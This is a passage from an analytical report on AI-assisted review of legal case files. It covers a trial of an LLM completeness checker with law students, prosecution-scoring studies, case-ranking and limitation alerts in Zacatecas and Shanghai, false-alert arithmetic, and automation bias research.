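A report that something is missing is harder to support because there is no passage to quote. "Not satisfied" may mean that the file lacks the item or that the search fetched the wrong four pages out of 55. Worledge and colleagues found such search failures rare on the 20 files they used for development. Current models can read all 55 pages at once, so they don't need the search, but they can still overlook a line. Criminal files with hours of video will need some kind of search for longer.

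The tool should therefore show where it looked. *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, a comment piece in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, argues that a court should be able to see what the system reviewed, which rule it applied and why it flagged or failed to flag an issue. For the rucksack file, a prosecutor who reads "No video found; searched 14 attachments; 1 could not be opened" knows to check the unopened attachment next.

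### Room for "unclear"

The students who prepared the answer key could mark an item "unclear", but did so in only 11 of 8,400 answers. The assistant can answer only "satisfied" or "not satisfied". When testing it, the researchers counted "unclear" in the answer key as "not satisfied", reasoning that the assistant should flag anything that needs another look.

Prosecutors would probably need the third answer more often. Police files contain blurred scans, recordings that will not play and statements in other languages. A program that must choose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" will sometimes mark an unreadable page as satisfied, and the prosecutor will not know that anything was in doubt. If it marks everything it cannot read as "not satisfied", the police will get requests for material they have already sent.

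Designers also need a rule for combining the parts of a requirement. A cautious rule marks the requirement "not satisfied" if any part is missing, "unclear" if nothing is missing but some part is in doubt, and "satisfied" only if every part is satisfied. The message for an "unclear" result should include the reason for the doubt, since a person can often resolve it in seconds by opening the file.

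### The trial with 66 law students

The researchers then tested whether the assistant helped people. They recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a research attorney from the court. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. The two groups sat in separate rooms and saw the same case files and checklist. Each student reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group.

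Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. The students' confidence hardly changed.

Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, and most requirements in most files had no defects. Recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer catches, therefore matters more for a tool that looks for defects. The table gives recall for the five requirements that had any defects. The last two columns, which cover sound items that students wrongly rejected, are calculated from the published rates.

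| Requirement | Defects | Recall without assistant | Recall with assistant | Wrong rejections without | Wrong rejections with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance | 14 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22 | 11 |

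In total, the unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects and the assisted students caught 75. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, the comparison between the request and the complaint. Wrong rejections fell from 128 to 70, so the assistant improved accuracy mainly by stopping students from rejecting sound papers, and much less by helping them find defective ones.

Accuracy in checking the debtor's address rose from 85% without the assistant to 92% with it, but recall fell from 0.68 to 0.63. Students with the assistant caught 12 of the 19 defects, while those without it caught 13. A difference of one defect is too small to show that the assistant did harm, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy figure would think that reviewers had become better at finding bad addresses.

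The numbers are small. Some files went to several students in the same group, so the 89 defects include some flaws counted more than once. Of the 11 most serious defects, those that should have stopped a judgment, the assisted students caught nine and the others eight. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 217 reviews per group, recall on the balance requirement also fell with assistance, from 0.82 to 0.76. After the researchers dropped a few files, it rose with assistance, from 0.79 to 0.86.

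When a student ran out of time, the website marked every unanswered item as satisfied. Any defects among those items would have counted as missed. Because the group without the assistant was slower, this may have exaggerated the assistant's effect on recall. But most items really were satisfied, so the rule would also have given slow students many correct answers they had not earned, and may have understated the assistant's effect on accuracy.

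The unaided students were also a demanding comparison because they had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, and more than twice the time staff usually get. The court had refused none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although the audit found major defects in six of them. A tool might help hurried staff more than it helped these students, or hurried staff might accept whatever it recommends. The court and the researchers are planning a year-long study.

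These were all civil cases about money, with standard documents and mostly factual questions. Criminal files vary more, and a person's liberty may depend on them. The trial makes it plausible that a completeness check with citations can help trained people work faster without missing more, but it gives no direct evidence about prosecutors.

### When the assistant was wrong

The trial also measured over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice in a case one would have judged correctly without it. For every wrong recommendation, Worledge and colleagues compared how the two groups had judged the same file. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but across the requirements they tended to accept a few wrong recommendations where the unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from following correct advice were larger than these losses.

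This method compares different people because each person can review a file for the first time only once. Some of the students who followed a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the assistant. The session also lasted only four hours. A reviewer who has seen the assistant get hundreds of files right may check its citations less carefully than a student who first used it that afternoon.

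Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers did not show that this advantage was more than chance. On the other, whether the request matched the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and the students using it 91%, so some students must have overruled it when it was correct.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced defendants' names in 155 files with names that Americans associate with different races and genders. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test did not cover addresses or spending patterns, which can also suggest a person's race or gender.

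### How small errors add up

Suppose a tool runs twelve checks on every file, each check is right 97% of the time, and an error on one check makes an error on another no more likely. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

The tool gives at least one wrong answer in about three files out of ten. To get all twelve answers right in 95% of files, each check would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

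Real errors tend to cluster. A badly scanned file can cause errors in several checks at once, so for the same accuracy per check, more of the other files are free of errors. With twelve checks at 97%, the share of files with no errors could be anywhere from 64%, if two errors never fell in the same file, to 97%, if all the errors always occurred together. A buyer can't tell where in that range a product falls if the supplier quotes only the accuracy per check.

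The Default Assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time on each requirement. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven requirements right in about 59% of files. The same calculation gives 63% for the students who used it and 42% for those who worked alone. Its help looks more valuable when measured by whole files than by the average gain of 5.3 points, but more than a third of the files students reviewed with it would still contain a mistake, which a single green tick for the whole file would hide.

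### Why one score misleads

Managers like a single number because it lets them compare hundreds of files. To calculate one, an office gives each item a weight w, which is larger for more important items, and a value x, which is 1 if the item is in the file and 0 if it is not. For n items, the usual completeness score is a weighted average:

Score = 100% × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

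The stricter alternative requires every item:

Complete = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

The Default Assistant combines the parts of each requirement into a single result, which is 1 if every part is present and 0 if any is missing.

Consider two theft files that each need ten items, with equal weights. In both cases the suspect denies being the thief.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Items present | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
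| What is missing | All identification evidence | Three routine forms |
| Weighted average | 90% | 70% |
| Every item present? | No | No |
| Likely result | Fails the evidential stage as it stands | An officer adds the forms that afternoon |

The average puts the files in the wrong order. The stricter rule fails both and gives no hint that one is nearly ready.

Better weights help somewhat. If identification counts ten times as much as any other item, File A drops to 47% and File B rises to 84%. But if the office passes every file that scores at least 90%, each essential item must carry more than 10% of the total weight to stop a file that lacks it from passing. At most nine items can carry that much, because ten would add up to more than 100%. No choice of weights can therefore make a 90% threshold safe for an offence with twelve essential items.

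The right weights also vary from case to case, which a fixed table of weights for theft cannot account for. Identification evidence may decide the rucksack case, but it would hardly matter if the suspect had confessed and the recording showed his face.

An office can apply the strict rule only to the essential items and list the rest. A message such as "Essential item missing: identification evidence" takes up little more screen space than "90%", and the prosecutor knows what to do about it.

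### Asking a language model how strong the file is

A designer might respond to these problems by dropping the formula and asking a language model for an overall rating. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested something similar with 20 real American police reports on shoplifting and drug offences. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 144,000 memos on whether to prosecute, each with a score. In the more detailed prompts, a score above 50 out of 100 meant filing charges. They varied the suspect's name and race, and whether the request came from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They also added a legal flaw to a copy of each report, such as unconstitutional police conduct or a misidentified suspect.

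The average score favoured prosecution in almost every condition, even when the request came from the defence. Race made no significant difference. With the detailed defence prompt, a minor flaw lowered the score by about 4 points, a moderate flaw by 6 and a severe one by 35. The detailed prompts often produced memos that mentioned the legal problem, but the score barely changed unless the flaw was severe. A prosecutor who read the memo might have noticed a problem that the score did not reflect.

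GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how a current model would rate the same reports. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. The models averaged 0.90 for cases that prosecutors had charged and 0.48 for cases they had dropped.

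Most cases in the collection ended in prosecution, which makes a high score for that outcome easier to reach, so the gap does not prove that the models lean towards charging. It does mean that they were poor at identifying the cases that prosecutors had stopped. The best model did fairly well when the reason was insufficient evidence, scoring 0.83, but scored only 0.58 when prosecutors had used their discretion to spare someone they considered guilty.

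A raw police file would probably be harder for a model, which would have to extract the facts from it. Lu and colleagues took the facts from documents that prosecutors had written to explain their decisions, and legal experts then tidied the evidence lists and removed phrases that revealed the outcome.

### What the list leaves out

In the Los Angeles cases, a completeness check protects the absent defendant, because each gap it finds is a reason to refuse or delay the plaintiff's judgment. In a prosecution office, the same kind of check shows the police how to strengthen the case against the suspect. A list drawn from the elements of theft covers what the prosecution needs to prove, but has no entry for evidence that somebody else committed the theft.

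Prosecutors must still disclose such evidence. In England and Wales this duty comes from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, whose code of practice also directs investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. A program cannot confirm that the schedules of unused material are complete, because an item an officer left off may exist only in a police system the program doesn't search.

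Inquiries that nobody made are harder still to detect. The rucksack suspect says he was across town. His phone, a bus ticket or a friend might support him, but if no officer checked, the file contains no document about it. An office can reduce the problem by adding an item to the list that asks whether the file records what the police did to test the suspect's account, or why they did nothing. The omission then shows up as a missing item. This works only for inquiries that someone thought of when writing the list. Every item on the list can still be in place when nobody noticed that a shop across the road had a second camera.

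An item can also be present and damage the prosecution's case. The waiter's first description is on the list and in the file, so the tool shows the prosecutor a tick. But the description mentions a beard, which the suspect does not have, so it may be the best evidence for the defence.

Calder and colleagues warn that a language model drafting a witness statement might add something the witness never said. The addition could make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or ruin a strong case if the defence discovers it and attacks the witness's credibility. A completeness check increases the first risk, because the invented sentence may cover the point to prove that was missing. The check would then change that point from "not satisfied" to "satisfied" and cite a line that does appear in the statement.

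### Writing for the checker

Officers will soon learn what passes the check. Even if the program checks the documents' contents and not just their file names, officers can paste in a standard paragraph that worked last time or enter "not applicable" wherever the form allows it. A disclosure schedule that lists nothing of interest takes much less time to write than an honest one and passes just as easily.

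Officers can do this without bad intentions. An officer at the end of a shift sees one field marked incomplete and looks for the quickest way to clear it. The pressure grows if the score becomes a target, as the triage acceptance rate did. An officer can also use a language model to write a fluent statement that mentions every point on the list.

An office can make it easier for officers to answer honestly by letting them enter "we do not have this" and give a reason. The file can then go forward with a visible gap, and the prosecutor can decide whether it matters. Someone should also regularly read a random sample of the items marked satisfied. If the same item keeps passing the check and then turning up in prosecutors' action plans, officers are probably filling it in just to get the file through.

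### Gujarat's tool for drug cases

Criminal justice agencies are building checklists of this kind, as Shanghai did for its 206 system. In April 2026, police in the western Indian state of Gujarat launched NARIT AI, a RAG tool for narcotics cases. An officer uploads the first information report, the document that opens a police investigation. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat Police launch AI-powered tool to strengthen NDPS case investigation and prosecution* (2026), the tool returns a checklist of evidence, the correct procedures and an account of the case's strengths and weaknesses. It also predicts the defence's arguments and suggests replies.

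Indian drug law is well suited to a checklist. In The Indian Express' *How Gujarat Police’s new AI tool aims to make drug-related cases stronger*, Abhay Soni, the police superintendent who conceived the tool, explained that a lapse in a single step can free the accused even when the evidence is overwhelming. Many of the steps leave a record that a program could look for.

NARIT AI does only part of that job. In the published accounts, officers upload the first report, made at the start of a case, rather than the finished case file. The tool can therefore list what an officer should collect, but someone else has to check whether it arrived. It also does much more than check completeness. The Indian Express reports that it produces an investigation plan, a draft chargesheet and a summary for the court. An officer could easily treat a predicted defence argument as one more gap to close, when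 it might be a reason to doubt that the police have the right person. Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026) describes a narrower project, in which India's Supreme Court and the engineering institute IIT Madras are testing prototypes that deal with defects in court filings.

Soni told The Indian Express that the tool eliminates hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because it answers only from a closed collection of laws and judgments. He was more cautious with NDTV, calling the possibility very low. The cautious claim is more credible because, as Calder and colleagues explain, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces the risk, but a model can still make things up, for instance when the search fails to find the right document.

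State auditors criticised Gujarat's home department for failing to store seized drugs properly. The police told the auditors that rats had destroyed more than 114 kilograms of cannabis. A checklist would mark the seizure record in such a case file as present, even if the drugs themselves had been destroyed.

There is little evidence so far about the tool's effect. The developers built it in three months and spent the last month on field trials. Officials said its results agreed with the laws and judgments in its database, but the published accounts give no error rates or comparison with officers working without it. In April the police had not yet signed the contract for the rollout, which was to begin with about five teams.

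Officials expect the software to lead to more convictions. The conviction rate in Gujarat's drug cases fell from 44.4% in 2020 to 25% in 2022, but a later rise would be hard to attribute to the software. IANS's *Gujarat DGP orders crackdown on drug cases* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state's police chief told every police station to pursue drug offences, including those involving small quantities. IANS's *Gujarat Police to set up anti-narcotics wing in every city* (2026) reports that by September the police were setting up specialised units in every district to take over these investigations. Either change could alter the conviction rate by itself. Wrongful convictions also raise the rate, so the police would need to have independent lawyers read a sample of the files to learn whether the cases had become sounder.

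## Ranking cases and raising procedural alerts

A completeness check deals with one file at a time. An office with thousands of open files must also decide which one a prosecutor reads next, and notice when a time limit is running out on a file nobody is reading. Software can help with both jobs, but its mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong report about a video, because the office has no record of the correct order of cases to check against.

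### The weekly list in Zacatecas

The state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, has far more files than its staff can work through. According to the Mexican news site Portico, a state legislator told the chief prosecutor that the office had ended 2023 with 215,543 case files. More than 86,000 were in temporary archive, and the office had declined to investigate more than 57,000 others, so by those figures about two thirds of the files were inactive.

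In January 2026 the office and researchers from the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university, described a system for ranking open cases in the unit that takes in new cases and tries to resolve them early. Each week a model estimates the probability that a case will end in closure or a transfer within six months, and prosecutors are to receive a ranked list of the 300 cases with the highest scores. They can ignore the list, and it does not change who handles a case.

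The developers trained the model on the office's electronic records from 2014 to 2024. To test it, they picked a past date, gave the model only the information available then, and checked how many of its top 300 cases had finished six months later. They repeated this for many dates and compared several methods. The counts below come from the average precision, the share of the 300 cases that finished.

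| Method | Precision | Cases finished, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.735 | about 220 |
| Extra trees (a similar method) | 0.691 | about 207 |
| Logistic regression (one weighted formula) | 0.618 | about 185 |
| Single decision tree | 0.573 | about 172 |
| Picking cases at random | 0.258 | about 77 |
| Ranking by past closure rates for each type of crime | 0.253 | about 76 |

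The developers chose the random forest, which found almost three times as many cases as chance. Knowing only the type of crime did not help. The simple formula found about 35 fewer cases than the random forest, but a lawyer could read its weights on one page, so some offices might reasonably prefer it.

The results held up on newer data running to January 2025, but not in a second unit, which handles cases without an identified suspect. There the models were much less precise and only modestly better than the ranking by crime type.

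### What a high place on the list means

No prosecutor had the list when the 220 cases in the test finished, so the test shows that the model can predict what the office will do without it. Pointing a prosecutor to those cases might bring some closures forward or change nothing. Nobody trained the model to find the cases where an hour of a prosecutor's time would matter most, and those might be halfway down the ranking.

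The model's strongest predictor is the number of times in the past year that the records show a case as "initiated", which happens when one unit transfers it to another. The same counts over six months and two years are the next strongest. Whether a suspect was under arrest at the start matters less. Since a transfer can also count as finishing a case, the model may partly be predicting that repeatedly transferred cases will be transferred again.

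Suppose the rucksack file had moved between units four times this year, while a file on a serious assault had sat untouched for eight months. The model would probably rank the rucksack file higher, even if the evidence in the assault case were stronger. It cannot compare the evidence because the case management system records procedural events, not the contents of the files.

This ranking is still a sensible way to find work that is nearly finished, which is how the developers present it. But a busy prosecutor could take the words "priority list" to mean that the cases at the top are the most important, so "Likely to finish soon" would be a more accurate heading.

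### A trial that could count the same work twice

The developers plan to test the list in a randomised trial. Each week for six weeks, they will take the 600 highest-ranked cases and randomly mark 300 for priority review, while the other 300 go through the normal workflow. Prosecutors will not know which cases belong to which group. No case can enter twice, so each group should end up with about 1,800 cases, which the developers will follow for six months. Their January 2026 description contains no results and is inconsistent about whether the trial is planned or already under way.

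Randomising within the top 600 is a good choice. Both groups contain cases that were likely to finish anyway, so the model's predictive accuracy cannot produce a difference between them.

But the same prosecutors handle both groups. Suppose 1,300 cases in each group would normally finish. If staff take time from the unlisted cases to deal with the listed ones, the trial might end with 1,400 finished in one group and 1,200 in the other. That looks like a gain of 200, yet the total is 2,600 either way. The developers would therefore also need to check the unit's total output and the cases ranked below the top 600, which are outside the trial and the most likely to suffer from the list.

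### How a low rank can end a case

A unit that receives 320 cases a week and can deal with 300 will have about 1,000 cases waiting after a year. Every case waits longer if staff take the oldest first, but each gets its turn. If they always take the highest-ranked first, the same low-ranked cases can be passed over every week, even though nobody has decided to drop them. While those cases wait, witnesses move away, shops record over their camera footage and time limits expire.

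A model that relies on recent activity can make this worse. The Zacatecas model uses the time since the last event in a case as an input, so a neglected file is likely to fall further in the ranking. When the developers retrain the model, few cases of this kind will have finished, and its predictions will look accurate partly because the office acted on them.

Some British police forces have used scores more directly to decide which crimes to pursue. Kent Police's Evidence Based Investigation Tool (EBIT) estimated how likely officers were to solve an assault or public order offence. Norfolk Constabulary tried an algorithm that advised officers whether to investigate a burglary further, though they could overrule it. Solvability depends more closely on the evidence than the Zacatecas score does. But a burglary with no known witness may score low because the police have not questioned the neighbours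 yet, and if they close the case, they will not find out whether a neighbour saw anything.

An office can limit the damage from ranking by reserving part of the list for cases chosen in other ways. Of 300 places, it might fill 250 by score, give 30 to serious or long-waiting cases and draw 20 at random from the bottom of the ranking. The random cases make the list somewhat less efficient, but without them the office cannot learn how many low-ranked cases were worth pursuing. A maximum waiting time, after which a person must read the file whatever its score, would also help.

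The developers in Zacatecas checked whether the list favoured some places or crimes. Results varied more in small municipalities than in the state capital. They were about as good for most types of crime as for simple theft, although property damage stood out. These comparisons are useful, but a list can be unbiased between municipalities and still rank its most serious cases at the bottom.

### Flagging cases that may have expired

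The Zacatecas system also takes the 1,000 cases it ranks as least likely to finish and flags those that seem to have passed their limitation period, after which the state can no longer prosecute. The records give only a broad category of crime, and one category can include offences with different limits. The developers therefore tried three rules, based on the minimum, mean and maximum limit for each category.

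| Limit applied | Flagged among the 1,000 lowest-ranked | Flagged among 1,000 picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 652 | 139 |
| Mean | 319 | 51 |
| Maximum | 110 | 31 |

Between a tenth and two thirds of these cases may have expired, depending on the rule. The developers use the mean as a compromise, but an average limit may not apply to any real offence. If a category contained one offence with a three-year limit and another with a nine-year limit, the mean would be six years. The software would then fail to flag the first offence after four years, when it had already expired, and would flag the second after seven, when the state could still prosecute it.

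The last column is also in doubt because the developers' results table gives 51 flags for the random selection under the mean rule, while their text gives 230. If 51 is correct, the model's bottom 1,000 contains about six times as many apparently expired cases as the random selection. If 230 is correct, it contains only 1.4 times as many, and two of the other models do worse than random selection. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it also appears in an appendix.

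A larger gap in the calculation is that the system does not reconstruct events that interrupt or suspend a limitation period under the Zacatecas criminal code. A case may appear to be two years past the limit when a step taken by the authorities has kept it within the limit. The developers therefore treat a flag as a reason to review the file and warn against reading it as a legal finding. They plan to record what staff do after each flag, how long the decision takes and how often the review confirms that the limit has passed. The confirmation rate would be the most useful of these measures, because nobody yet knows how many of the 319 flags are right.

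This task may not need a prediction. Ordinary code can compare dates in every open file, whereas the Zacatecas flag covers only the 1,000 lowest-ranked cases and misses any expired case ranked higher. The flag also comes too late to save a case, so it only helps an office clear out expired ones. An alert three months before the limit would give a prosecutor time to act. The minor offence in its fifth month, with a six-month limit, needs that kind of alert.

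In the unit for unidentified suspects, the mean rule flagged 780 of the 1,000 lowest-ranked cases and 499 of 1,000 picked at random. If those figures are even roughly right, individual alerts are of little use there. The head of the office needs to know that half of the unit's cases may be beyond saving.

### Sorting new reports in Turin

An office may want software to sort cases before anyone ranks them. Cerini, Deidda and colleagues, in *Integrating Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems in the Italian Judicial System*, describe the prosecutor's office in Turin, which receives about 540 crime reports a day, many of them scanned from paper or handwritten. Staff must register each report, classify the offence and pass it to the right group of prosecutors. Under the proposal, AI would help with this work while people keep control of the result.

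If a classifier sent 5% of the reports to the wrong group, it would make 27 mistakes a day. Teams would probably catch most of them, because a fraud team that receives a domestic violence report will notice and send it on. The delay could still endanger the victim. Mistakes are harder to catch when a report reaches the right team with the wrong classification, for instance if the software labels repeated threats as a single minor incident.

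In October 2025, Italy's High Council for the Judiciary distinguished organisational work, where AI may assist under supervision, from judicial work proper, where it may not influence the assessment of facts and law. Classifying a crime report is hard to place in either category because it is an office task that, as Cerini and colleagues acknowledge, requires complex interpretation. They also find that the AI Act's exemption for "preparatory" tasks can be read in more than one way, and warn that classification and prioritisation can harm vulnerable groups if the training data reflect unequal policing or reporting.

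About 150,000 of Turin's roughly 200,000 reports a year concern unknown suspects. The Zacatecas models did badly on these, so Turin would have reason to test any ranking separately on those cases.

### What an alert should contain, and who should get it

A fixed rule suits most procedural alerts. Prediction makes sense only when the program must first interpret something, such as whether an interview amounts to a denial. Prosecutors should be able to see which method produced an alert, because a wrong date is easy to correct, but correcting a wrong interpretation may require reading the whole interview.

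As with an alert about a missing document, the message should describe the file and state what the program could not check, for example "Offence recorded 7 months ago; usual limit 6 months; exceptions not checked".

The software should interrupt users only for urgent problems. If a suspect's custody limit ends tomorrow, an alert should appear on the screen immediately and stay there until someone deals with it. A wrong reference number can go on a list for later. Alerts should usually go first to the person who can fix the problem, and to a supervisor only if a serious problem is still unresolved close to the deadline.

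### Alerts that judges' superiors can see

Shanghai's courts have built alerts on a much larger scale, for judges rather than prosecutors. Jia (2024), president of the city's High People's Court, reports in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts") that by June 2024 the courts had built 1,390 models to detect problems in cases and embedded more than 320 of them in the system judges work in. When a case reaches a certain step, such as scheduling a hearing, the relevant model runs and can display a warning.

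The next phase is due for completion by the end of 2026. Its specification for suppliers, the Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, lists well over 200 models. Some check for problems affecting basic rights, such as a criminal defendant without a lawyer or a judgment that leaves out the defence lawyer's arguments, and another checks how judgments write units of measurement.

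To limit overload, the system will sort alerts by risk and deliver them either silently or as forced notifications. For alerts about related cases, the judge mainly responsible gets a pop-up window, while the presiding judge and the clerk see a static notice. If several models find problems at the same step, the judge gets one combined message. Judges can mark each alert as helpful or unhelpful and give a reason, so the developers know which models to repair.

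Some of the other design choices could undo this. The combined message puts the alerts with the highest "helpful" rate first, so a common spelling mistake could appear above a rare but serious breach. If judges leave a low-risk alert unanswered for long enough, the system can temporarily force it onto their screens. They may have overlooked the alert, but they may also have ignored it because it is useless, in which case forcing it on them makes the problem worse. The Shanghai High Court also wants reports on how promptly each court responds and a "red flower" list of the best courts and departments, which could lead judges to click "helpful" without reading the alerts, just to keep the figures up.

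Many of the warnings also go to judges' superiors. According to Jia, the system automatically reminds court and division heads about slow cases. In one example, data analysis found that certain representatives' clients received suspended sentences far more often than usual. The system now monitors those representatives and alerts the judges' superiors, who must review the cases within a set period. Jia presents this as a safeguard against corruption, and it may well catch some. But the same pattern would also flag an unusually good defence lawyer, whose clients would then face extra scrutiny.

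Courts elsewhere in China have gone further. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines official accounts of two platforms. In the city of Yibin, the software flags politically sensitive or difficult cases to a court leader and records any failure to respond. If a judge misses a deadline, it can freeze the case until the judge reports to the leader. In Jiangxi province, higher courts can use the platform's data to evaluate judges.

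Court leaders used to influence cases through spoken instructions that left no trace. Papagianneas explains that the platforms make them choose from a fixed list of measures and record what they did. That record could help a judge under improper pressure. However, the accounts of these systems come from the courts themselves and describe how the systems should work, without showing how judges behave under them.

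Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under Constant View"), expects judges to become more cautious. Shanghai's earlier warning system already had 23 points at which it could raise an explicit alert. Fan argues that even a system that raises no alert until something looks wrong affects judges, because they know a superior could be watching at any time. Since the results feed into promotion and pay, judges are safest if they follow the formal standard and use as little discretion as possible. Fan relies on theory and official documents and does not measure the effect, but the incentive is easy to recognise. Prosecutors would have the same incentive if the head of the office could see their alerts, and this would make commission errors more likely.

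Shanghai's project began with warnings about defects and will now extend to helping judges handle their cases, according to the court's companion specification, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*. The 206 system expanded in the same way.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an office checks 1,000 files, of which 50 have a certain defect. If the check flags 90% of defective files (its sensitivity), it catches 45 of the 50. If it leaves 90% of sound files unflagged (its specificity), it still wrongly flags 95 of the other 950.

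| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts are right:

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

A supplier could truthfully advertise this product as 90% accurate even though two out of three alerts would be false and waste the prosecutor's time. Sound files outnumber defective ones by 19 to one, so a small error rate on the sound files produces more false alerts than correct ones.

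The result depends heavily on specificity and on how common the defect is. The last row below uses a defect rate of 59.4%, the share of files in the inspectors' sample from England and Wales that fell short of the National File Standard.

| Situation | Alerts that are right | Unflagged files that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 83% | 0.5% |
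| 59.4% of files defective | 93% | 14% |

Reducing false alarms makes the alerts much more reliable, while catching more defects hardly helps. In the last row, where most files are defective, prosecutors will find that the alerts are nearly always right and may come to trust the tool, even though one in seven unflagged files has a defect. An office cannot assume that a supplier's figures from one police force will hold in another.

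Running more checks on each file increases the chance of a false alert. With twelve independent checks at 90% specificity, about 72% of sound files would receive at least one false alert. At 99% specificity, about 11% would.

People rarely look for the five missed defects because finding them takes so long. If checking an alert takes three minutes, checking all 140 takes seven hours and turns up 45 defects, or about nine minutes per defect. Reading the 860 unflagged files at 20 minutes each would take 287 hours and turn up five, or about 57 hours per defect. Managers are unlikely to order that, so these omission errors stay in the files unless someone reads a sample.

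### When people stop reading alerts

People who check alert after alert and find nothing wrong start to dismiss them unread, which is called alert fatigue. If the prosecutor in the example dismisses a third of the alerts at random, 15 of the 45 correct ones are lost. Together with the five defects the tool missed, 20 of the 50 now get through, so the sensitivity of the whole check falls from 90% to 60%.

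Hospitals have the longest experience with automated alerts, from software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In the review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. In a later study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts examined. Reviewers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate.

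Most of the overrides were therefore good decisions, often because the alert did not matter for that patient, but a large minority were not. If a prosecution office required a written reason for every override to reduce their number, it would slow down the sensible ones as well as the careless ones. It would do better to check a sample of dismissed alerts for each rule. If nearly all the dismissals under a rule were correct, the office should fix that rule or switch it off.

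## Why people over-trust automated advice

A prosecutor who has dismissed a dozen useless alerts may still accept a green tick without opening the video it refers to. Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same person at the same time, because dismissing an alert and accepting a tick both avoid the work of checking.

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from pilots, doctors and students, often working in simulators where mistakes harmed nobody. None of the participants in the experiments below were prosecutors, but several of the tools they used resembled a completeness check, including one that warned about prescription errors but missed some.

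### The flight experiment

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, whereas the gauges and map were always right.

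The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka's averages imply the following scores.

| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
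| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students who had the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistakes. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They got about eleven more events right where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. A manager who saw only the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would not know that it had also caused mistakes that the unaided students hardly ever made.

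The students did not think especially highly of the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can depend on a tool that they consider mediocre, so asking prosecutors in a survey whether they trust their software would be a poor way to find out whether they check its output.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

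### Where the trust comes from

The simplest explanation is that trusting the advice saves effort. On the rucksack file, a prosecutor can read a tick in a second but needs several minutes to watch the video. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI advice, found that how thoroughly people verified the output affected the quality of their decisions.

Laziness cannot fully explain why people over-trust automated advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". A prosecutor might open the video from the wrong hour, see the right café and door, and never read the clock in the corner. An office that counts how often prosecutors open the evidence would record this as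 a proper check.

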